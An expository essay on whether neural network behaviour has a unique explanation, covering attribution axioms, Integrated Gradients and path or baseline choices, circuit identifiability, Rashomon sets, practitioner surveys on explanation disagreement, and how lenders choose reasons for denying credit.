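# Whether a neural network's behaviour should have one explanation, and how conditions on explanations can single one out

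## What it means for an explanation to be unique

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which a training process sets by fitting examples. After training, the function does not change, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights about why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore built many procedures that produce explanations, meaning short accounts of what the network did in terms a person can follow. These procedures often disagree about the same output of the same network.

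Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use four standard methods to explain why a network that predicts diabetes from medical records gives a positive prediction for one patient. The simplest method measures how steeply the output changes with each feature, and it ranks the diabetes pedigree function, a score for family history, first. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing payoffs, ranks glucose first and counts body mass index against the diagnosis. LIME fits a simpler model in the neighbourhood of the patient's data, while Integrated Gradients adds up slopes between a reference input and the patient's. Both count body mass index towards the diagnosis, but they differ on the other features, with LIME highlighting insulin and Integrated Gradients highlighting blood pressure.

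These four answers may all be correct, each to a slightly different question, or some of them may be wrong. One way to make progress is to list the properties that any acceptable explanation must have and check how many candidates have them all. If exactly one does, the disagreement is over, at least for people who accept those properties. But the properties can be badly chosen even if only one candidate has them all, and that candidate can misdescribe the network even if the properties are sensible.

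### Attributions and mechanisms

For questions of uniqueness, an explanation is the output of a procedure that takes a network, an input and some further choices. Rawal and colleagues write it as $e = \mathcal{E}(x, m)$, where $x is the input and $m$ is the model, which leaves the further choices implicit in $\mathcal{E}$. Many such choices are possible. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examine 26 methods that simulate the removal of features, and find that three decisions determine each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They construct more than 60 further methods by recombining the options.

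Most of these methods produce an attribution, which assigns each input feature a number representing how much it contributed to a given output. The features might be the pixels of an image or the columns of a medical record.

The other kind of explanation concerns the network's internal mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is an algorithm simpler than the network. The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour, together with a mapping from the activity of those units to the values of the algorithm's variables. In the paper's example, a vision network recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that there are four right angles. A full mechanistic explanation would describe that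 procedure and identify the neurons that carry out each step.

Many researchers require an attribution to depend only on the function a network computes, so that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A mechanistic explanation describes how a network computes its outputs, so it can't and shouldn't meet this requirement.

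### Baselines, paths and three common conditions

Write $F$ for the network, restricted to a single output such as the probability of one label, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input. Credit for an output makes sense only by comparison with something. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened in the cause's absence. The baseline $x'$ is the reference input that stands for absence: an all-black image, say, or a vector of zeros for text. An attribution is then a vector

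$$A(x, x', F) = (a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output at $x$, relative to the baseline.

A path is a route through input space along which the baseline turns into the actual input, that is, a curve $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. Given a path, there is a natural way to share out the change in output. Walk along the path in tiny steps, multiply the slope of $F$ in feature $i$ by the distance feature $i$ has just moved, and add up the products:

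$$a_i = \int_0^1 \dot\gamma_i(t)\; \partial_i F\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\, dt,$$

where $\partial_i F$ is the slope of $F$ in feature $i$ and $\dot\gamma_i$ is the speed at which that feature moves.

Any attribution of this form is a path method, and Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. The path is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the final attributions. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a hidden modelling choice and treat choosing it as a separate problem. They prove that their axioms allow only one way of dividing the credit along any given path, but the path itself must still be chosen.

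A condition, or axiom, is a property that every acceptable explanation must have. Three conditions recur throughout the work on attribution, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state them precisely. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

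Dummy requires that a feature on which the function does not depend receive zero:

$$\text{if } F \text{ does not vary in } x_i, \text{ then } a_i = 0.$$

Linearity requires that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their attributions:

$$A(x, x', \alpha F + \beta G) = \alpha A(x, x', F) + \beta A(x, x', G).$$

Path methods satisfy all three (where the integral exists), whichever path one takes. So the three conditions can't select a path by themselves.

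### Many answers, one answer or none

Conditions constrain explanations much as equations constrain unknowns. For example, the toy model $F(x) = x_1 x_2$ has three features but ignores $x_3$. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$ to 6 at the input $(2, 3, 1)$. The unknowns are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$.

Completeness requires $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 6$, and dummy requires $a_3 = 0$. Infinitely many solutions satisfy both, including $(6, 0, 0)$, $(0, 6, 0)$, $(3, 3, 0)$ and even $(100, -94, 0)$. One could argue that $x_1$ and $x_2$ should share the credit equally, because neither has any effect without the other. This adds the equation $a_1 = a_2$ and leaves only $(3, 3, 0)$. One could also argue that credit should be proportional to how far each feature moved from the baseline, which was 2 units for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. Adding this rule instead gives $3a_1 = 2a_2$ and leaves only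 $(2.4, 3.6, 0)$. No solution satisfies both rules, because together they force $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, while the total has to be 6.

Each person here has a unique answer, but the answers differ, so uniqueness alone can't make an answer right. Counting the conditions also tells us little, because some may follow from others. Completeness and dummy already require $x_1$ and $x_2$ to receive 6 jointly, so adding that as a condition rules out no further answers.

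The analogy needs one correction, because a condition like linearity relates the lists of numbers that one method assigns to different models, rather than constraining a single list. The unknown in a uniqueness theorem is therefore a whole method, meaning a rule that covers every model and input in some stated range. Proving the theorem means showing that exactly one such rule meets the conditions.

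Linearity is a powerful condition for this reason. Consider $G(x) = 4x_1 + x_2^2$ at the same input and baseline. The term $4x_1$ depends on $x_1$ alone, so dummy gives the other features nothing for it and completeness gives $x_1$ the full 8. Likewise, $x_2$ gets all 9 units from $x_2^2$. Linearity adds these together, so the attribution has to be $(8, 9, 0)$. The same argument shows that, once the baseline is fixed, the three conditions leave exactly one answer for any model that is a sum of one-feature terms. Different answers are possible only when the model has terms such as $x_1 x_2$, where features act jointly. Moving $x_1$ from baseline to input before $x_2$ gives all 6 units to $x_2$, the opposite order gives all 6 to $x_1$, and the straight line splits them 3 and 3. Neural networks contain many such interactions, so theorists have had to look for further conditions, including the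 four lists that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove sufficient to single out Integrated Gradients.

### Unique relative to what

An explanation is unique if it is the only one in a given class of candidates that answers a given question and meets a given list of conditions. Changing the question, the class or the conditions can change how many explanations qualify.

An explanation is unique only within a class of candidates, which is easy to overlook. Sundararajan and colleagues present Integrated Gradients as the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike, but point out that another method also qualifies if the class includes averages over several paths. That method changes the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients credits the whole change of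 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The average over orders gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

The uniqueness of a mechanistic explanation is called identifiability, a term Méloux and colleagues take from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that one could in principle infer the true value from the data. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity. The standards have to be fixed because explanations with different purposes or levels of detail need not compete. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying, but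 propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are four candidate circuits: neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both, with any node outside the circuit set to 0. All but the first reproduce the network's output for each input. If we also prefer smaller circuits, $A$ alone and $B$ alone are tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them.

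Suppose we also require the circuit to predict what happens when an experimenter forces one node to a chosen value. With $A$ forced to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit that contains only $B$ still predicts the output $X$, which is wrong when $X = 0$. The circuit that contains only $A$ fails in the same way when the experimenter forces $B$. Only the two-node circuit meets this requirement. If we then also require the circuit to have a single node, no circuit qualifies, even though the network hasn't changed.

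*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines uniqueness in terms of best fit. A task consists of a distribution $\mu$ over questions about the network, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's actual behaviour. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest average error, allowing for symmetries accepted in advance. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. If none do, the best explanation may be unique and still fit badly, so the paper recommends reporting its remaining error too.

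The definition allows for symmetries because some differences between explanations do not change what they predict. Suppose an analyst describes a network with two intermediate variables, sentiment and topic, and scores sentiment from 0 to 1. A colleague lists topic first, scores sentiment from 0 to 100, and divides by 100 at the next step. The two descriptions imply the same predictions. An explanation is unique up to relabelling when all the valid answers differ only in this way, in names, order or scale. More generally, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence can pick out a class of indistinguishable hypotheses without picking out one hypothesis within it. Whether that is enough depends on how the hypotheses in the class differ. They note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available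 data, a method may reliably recover some quantity without recovering sentiment or topic separately, a problem that relabelling cannot fix. The circuits $A$ alone and $B$ alone are also not relabellings of each other, despite the symmetry between the nodes, because they imply opposite predictions about what forcing $A$ will do.

### One network or several

A different kind of multiplicity often goes by a similar description. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives a formal definition. Choose a reference model $\tilde f$, a loss $L$ that measures prediction error, and a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. The Rashomon set then contains every model $f$ in the chosen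 class whose expected loss is close enough to the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(\tilde f(x), y)] + \varepsilon.$$

Models in the set may make different predictions. They may also make the same prediction from different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) regard this as a deeper problem than the faults of any one explanation method, because even a faithful explanation then depends on which model training happened to produce.

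That is a serious worry for anyone choosing a model or trying to learn about the world from one, but it is separate from the worry about uniqueness. Rawal and colleagues describe two linear models that make similar predictions, one with weights 0.7 and 0.3 on its two features and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. These models weigh the features differently, so their explanations ought to differ, and both can be true. The four conflicting accounts of the diabetes prediction all concern one network with one set of weights and one patient, so a difference between models can't explain why they conflict.

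The two kinds of multiplicity get mixed together in practice. Researchers usually compare the features behind two models' decisions using attributions, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* warns that disagreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Some of the disagreement may come from the attribution method, and a comparison between two networks can't show how much. If the network is held fixed, any disagreement has to come from the questions, candidates and conditions that people bring to it.

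## Reasons to want one explanation, and reasons to accept several

People who use explanation methods at work often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all (24) thought that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they didn't treat a difference in the numbers as disagreement. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

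Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods on tables, text and images. One of their networks uses seven features from a dataset called COMPAS to predict whether a criminal defendant will get a high or low risk score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works by sampling, ranked patches very similarly (a correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

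The same researchers showed another 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation fitted their intuition. One participant called Integrated Gradients more rigorous than SmoothGrad "based on the paper and axioms", so uniqueness theorems influence some users.

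The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations arbitrarily or don't know how to. That figure comes from the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured how well each explanation fitted the model.

A more recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggests the same, though it did not ask about disagreement directly. When asked how they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or documentation, 47.1% cited popularity and 29.4% cited rigorous research (they could give several reasons). Some 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. About three quarters still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, though Moshkovitz and colleagues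 warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. These samples are too small to give reliable rates for the whole field, but they make it doubtful that practitioners already share a good way of settling conflicts between explanations.

### The case for one answer

A network performs one computation on a given input, so if two accounts describe different computations at the same level of detail, at least one is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) each studied a network trained on the same algorithmic task. Both groups produced mechanistic explanations that looked valid, but the two were inconsistent. Without agreed criteria for choosing between them, other researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own taste.

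In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations of a network's behaviour have a definite target, which they call the ur-explanation. This is the idealised explanation of the behaviour in terms of the internal structures the network learned, and they hold that it is unique. An explanation is faithful to it to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough.

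This is a good argument that explanations can be right or wrong, but a weaker argument that only one usable explanation can be right. The complete list of weights and operations is unique, but nobody can read it. Every readable explanation leaves things out, and two explanations can leave out different things without either containing a false statement.

Another, more practical reason to want one explanation is that someone with an interest in the outcome can exploit a choice among several. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a loan. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, whereas a bank explaining a refusal would rather give one that the applicant can't contest. The bank can choose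 the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and often the set of people with whom the method compares the applicant.

A bank explaining a loan decision can have many explanations to choose from. Many explanations of loan decisions are counterfactual, meaning they name a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. All of them may be true, and the bank can still leave out any that would embarrass it.

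A rule that singles out one explanation would solve this only if the bank can't write the rule after seeing the explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example. A provider generates all the valid explanations and finds that the best one, judged by how few features it changes, involves the applicant's gender. The provider would prefer to report another, so it announces a different criterion that also seems reasonable and ranks its preferred explanation first. The new criterion gives every explanation a different score, so the reported explanation is uniquely best, but the provider has still picked the one it wanted, which requiring a unique best explanation was supposed to prevent.

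Bordt and colleagues think that a complicated black-box function has no unique true reason for its decisions. Instead of recommending a search for the one correct explanation, they advise an outside examiner to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decision function directly. Their evidence shows that having several explanations can do harm, but not that a single correct one exists.

Reproducibility is another common reason to want one answer. Two competent analysts who study the same network should be able to get the same result. But they can do that without believing the result is the only correct one, as long as the first analyst reports the method, the baseline and the other settings. Another paper titled *Position* (2026), on the stability of explanations, recommends roughly the same practice. It says that claims about stability should name the method behind them, and that nobody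 should assume other methods will give the same result. Reporting the settings does not help when an explanation changes because one model replaces another with the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies that separate problem.

A more drastic response is to train the network so that explanation methods disagree less about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust during training. This might be useful to someone who has yet to deploy a model, but it produces a different network, and agreement between two methods about the new network doesn't show which of them was right about the old one.

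Finally, people like to have one explanation. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research on the preference for accounts that bring scattered observations into one coherent story, and on the need for "cognitive closure", a desire for a definite conclusion. If an explanation is meant to help someone understand, two conflicting explanations may well fail. But the wish for closure is not evidence that the network has only one explanation, and it could easily lead people to stop looking too soon, as the participants who chose whichever explanation fitted their intuition may have done.

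### The case for several

Explanatory pluralism is the view in the philosophy of science that the world is too complex for any single explanation to describe fully. Different explanations can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. The neuroscientist David Marr, for example, distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. Applied to the rectangle-recognising network from the previous section, these levels give three compatible descriptions: it tells rectangles from other shapes, it finds edges and right angles and checks that there are four right angles, and it multiplies matrices on a chip.

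The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account of why-questions lets us apply the same idea to attributions. In his account, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. These are different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

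A baseline plays much the same role as van Fraassen's alternatives. "Why did the network predict diabetes for this patient, rather than what it predicts for an average patient?" is a different question from one that compares her with a healthy woman of the same age. If age raises the predicted risk, it can be part of the answer to the first question but not the second, because the two women are the same age. So changing the baseline may change the question, in which case the two answers don't conflict.

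In the COMPAS experiments, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and that Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with Gradient×Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while the other two also account for the feature's size or its distance from a baseline. A feature with a steep slope and a value near zero can therefore matter a great deal by the first measure and hardly at all by the second.

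*GRANITE* (2026) traces further disagreement to how methods treat features that act jointly and features that are correlated. It divides the data into regions where these factors matter less, so the methods agree more there. *XALIGN* (2026) takes the more general pluralist view that disagreement between explanations is a source of insight into a model rather than a weakness.

If every disagreement between two methods means that they address different questions, no method can ever be wrong. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a similar objection to van Fraassen in 1987, arguing that almost anything can explain anything unless something limits what counts as a relevant answer. One remedy is to require that people can state the question without mentioning the method. "Compared with an average patient" passes this test. The choice of path usually fails it, since hardly anyone wants to know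 why the output changed along a straight line rather than along some other route. Sometimes two baselines are rival answers to one question. If one analyst represents the absence of information with a black image and another with a blurred one, they mean to ask the same thing, and at least one of them may have chosen badly.

On the pragmatic view, what people can do with an explanation matters more than which question it answers, so several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network well enough for their purposes. Méloux and colleagues associate this view with van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, and illustrate it with a dispute over a method that searches a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that the method's interventions may activate dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents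 the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, in part, that the explanation still allowed them to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues think that clarifying the goals resolved the debate. That seems right for anyone whose goal is control, but the original complaint still applies for someone who wants to know what the network does when nobody intervenes on it. "Prediction" also needs a more precise definition, because two explanations can agree on every test so far and differ on the next, as the single-node circuits in the previous section did.

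Pluralists can also point to physics, where even a mature theory may not have a unique form. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, displaced by $x$. Lagrangian mechanics describes it by position and velocity, using the function

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} m \dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} k x^2,$$

and requires that the actual motion make the integral of $L$ over time stationary, so that tiny changes to the trajectory leave the integral unchanged to first order. Hamiltonian mechanics uses position and momentum $p$, starts from the total energy, and gives two equations:

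$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2} k x^2, \qquad \dot{x} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot{p} = -kx.$$

Both theories lead to $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, so no observation of the spring can favour one over the other. Méloux and colleagues say the two posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory to accept.

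The example may be less troubling than it looks. Setting $p = m\dot{x}$ translates each description into the other, and philosophers of physics dispute whether the two formulations differ in what they imply about the world. If they don't, they are closer to relabellings of one description than to competing descriptions.

Researchers can also get better evidence about neural networks than physicists can about the systems they study. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, they can read every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere. Although one would expect such evidence to decide between most rival explanations, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that passed strict causal tests, even in very small networks. Underdetermination is therefore a problem for mechanistic explanations too.

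### When plurality is a problem

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because their best examples are about different situations. Plurality seems to be a problem only when explanations are incompatible in the sense of Méloux and colleagues, that is, when they conflict despite sharing a goal and a way of simplifying. By this criterion, the two inconsistent mechanisms that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe are a problem, unless someone can show that they simplify the network in different ways. Plurality is harmless in the example of the average patient and the healthy patient of the same age.

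*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to attributions and gives a procedure for comparing two methods. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The second is to compare their baselines and their value functions, the rules for what the model outputs when only some features are present. For instance, one value function might fill in a missing income from the whole population, and another from people who resemble the applicant in other respects. The paper also lists the path among the things that must match. The last step is to estimate how much error each method's numerical approximation introduces. A disagreement should be reported as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

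This is a sensible way to catch false alarms, but it can make real disagreements disappear by definition. Two path methods that share a baseline and a path also share a formula, so their results can differ only by rounding. The remaining dispute is whether the baseline and path were good choices, which the procedure does not address.

A second gap matters most in adversarial settings. Whether two answers conflict depends on whether they address the same question, and somebody has to decide what the question is. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the complaint that it is unfair to compare methods that measure different things, and reply that this is exactly their point. An applicant rejected by a bank just asks why. If the bank chooses which version of her question to answer, it can mislead her without contradicting itself.

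### Reasons for refusing credit

US law lets lenders use more than one method to explain why they refused credit. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant its principal reasons. Many lenders use a scoring system that awards points for each factor and sets a minimum total. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable methods of picking out the reasons from such a system. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either.

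So the commentary accepts more than one comparison group, and the choice can change the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an applicant scores 45:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 15 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 14 | 2 | 19 | 7 |
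| Total | 45 | 61 | 16 | 69 | 24 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name credit history and income under the first method, and income and existing debt under the second. The reasons differ only because the methods use different baselines. The total score is a sum of terms that each depend on one factor, so completeness, dummy and linearity allow only one attribution for each baseline. The shortfalls in the table are that attribution with the signs reversed.

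The two lists do not conflict by the standard of Méloux and colleagues. One shows what separated the applicant from people who barely passed, the other shows what separated her from applicants in general, and both are true. But if she wants to know what she would need for approval next time, the comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful. Under the commentary, the lender does not have to tell her which group it used, so she may not know which question the lender has answered.

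The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. In this example, though, whether credit history was a principal reason depends on the comparison group. A lender that preferred not to mention it could choose the second method and, unless another rule prevented it, could do so after seeing both lists. Requiring lenders to pick one group in advance, use it for everyone and name it in the notice would remove most of this freedom. Each applicant would then get one explanation based on a named group, and nobody would have to claim that it was the only true one.

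That remedy depends on having a separate score for each factor. A neural network that takes in the same four factors produces only a total, and the factors may interact. The lender has to choose a method for dividing the total among the factors before it can calculate any shortfalls. Two lenders with the same network and comparison group could therefore give different reasons if they chose different methods.

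## How the baseline and the path change an attribution

A lender that divides up a network's score with a path method still has to choose a baseline and a path. A function of two variables is enough to show how much each choice matters. Take

$$f(x, y) = x^2 y$$

at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. The slope in $x$ is $2xy$ and the slope in $y$ is $x^2$. With these slopes, the path-method formula becomes

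$$a_x = \int_0^1 2\,x(t)\,y(t)\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt, \qquad a_y = \int_0^1 x(t)^2\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt.$$

### One function, several attributions

With the baseline at $(0, 0)$ the output starts at 0, so the two credits have to add up to 1. Suppose $x$ moves first. While $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ is still 0, so the slope $2xy$ is 0 all the way and $x$ gets nothing. Then $y$ goes from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1. The slope $x^2$ is now 1 throughout, and $y$ gets 1. If $y$ moves first, it moves while $x = 0$ and gets nothing, and then $x$ moves along $y = 1$ with slope $2x$, which adds up to 1. On the straight line $x = y = t$, so

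$$a_x = \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad a_y = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

At every point of this line the slope in $x$ is twice the slope in $y$, which is why $x$ gets twice the credit.

Curved paths give attributions between these answers. Along $y = x^k$ the attribution is $\left(\frac{2}{k+2}, \frac{k}{k+2}\right)$, so an analyst can give $x$ any share strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing a positive $k$. Setting $k = 2$ gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, which is also the average over the two orders and hence the Shapley value. A path that overshoots the endpoint can give shares outside this range. For example, going from $(0, 0)$ up to $(0, 2)$, across to $(1, 2)$ and back down to $(1, 1)$ gives $(2, -1)$.

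As with $x_1 x_2$ earlier, the paths give different attributions because the features interact, and the mixed slope $\partial^2 f / \partial x\, \partial y = 2x$ measures the strength of that interaction. By Green's theorem, when two paths share endpoints and do not cross, the credits they give $x$ differ by the integral of the mixed slope over the region between them. The two one-at-a-time paths enclose the whole unit square, where $2x$ integrates to 1, so their credits for $x$ differ by 1, which is the total credit to be divided between the features.

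If we keep the straight-line path but change the baseline, the credits change. From $(0, 1)$, only $x$ moves, so $x$ gets 1 and $y$ gets 0. From $(1, 0)$, only $y$ moves, with slope 1, so $y$ gets all the credit. From $(-1, 1)$, only $x$ moves, and its slope $2x$ is negative until $x$ reaches 0 and positive afterwards. The credit for $x$ falls to $-1$ in the first half of the path and returns to 0 in the second, so both credits are 0. They have to add up to 0 because the output at $(-1, 1)$ is already 1.

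| Baseline | Path | Credit to $x$ | Credit to $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $x$ first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0, 0)$ | $y$ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0, 0)$ | straight line | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | straight line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output rather than its difference from the baseline output. This rules out $(-1, 1)$. But $f$ is 0 at $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and those three baselines give three different attributions.

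### What can stand for absence in an image

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by its distance from the baseline, $x_i - x_i'$. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore gets zero, however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network correctly recognises a killer whale, but the attribution does not highlight the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives zero to pixels of that colour.

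The same paper includes a medical example. Suppose a network has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk. According to the paper, this happens because a baseline represents missing features, which should get no credit. The mistake is to treat a blood sugar of 0 as missing information.

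They then go through several alternatives for images. One sets each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its actual one. No pixel then matches its baseline, but the resulting image contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing detail, but blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth regions tend to get little credit and edges get a lot. Another seemingly neutral choice is the average of all training images. For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this average as a uniform grey, so grey pixels would get no credit.

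A baseline of random noise avoids favouring one colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, and these get almost no credit. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines reduces this problem. Erion and colleagues' method, expected gradients, draws its baselines from the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues find that the average needs more samples to converge than a single baseline does. They acknowledge that averaging replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, and they do not name a best option.

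Looking at the resulting pictures doesn't show which attribution is right either. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label, and trained a network that scored above 99%. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digit, which is what a person would expect to matter.

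### Other routes from the baseline to the input

The straight line from a black image to a photograph consists of dimmed copies of the photograph. In the examples Sturmfels and colleagues plot, the output for the correct class rises steeply while the image is still very dark and then barely changes, so most of the credit comes from images unlike ordinary photographs. Many researchers have kept the path formula but looked for a better path.

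In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace some of the speckle in attribution maps to steep slopes on irrelevant pixels along the straight line. Ideally they would choose the path that minimises the total absolute credit, where positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Finding that path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so they approximate it step by step. At each step, the algorithm moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute slopes (the bottom 10%, say) among those that have not reached their final values.

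The method's own paper clearly states that the path follows the smallest slopes, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as following the steepest. The difference changes the attribution for $x^2 y$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Both slopes start at 0, so both variables move slightly. Then $y$ has the smaller slope and moves all the way to 1 before $x$ continues, which gives the attribution $(1, 0)$ in the limit of tiny steps. Moving the variable with the steeper slope would instead keep the path on the line $x = 2y$ until $x$ reached 1, and give $(1/3, 2/3)$.

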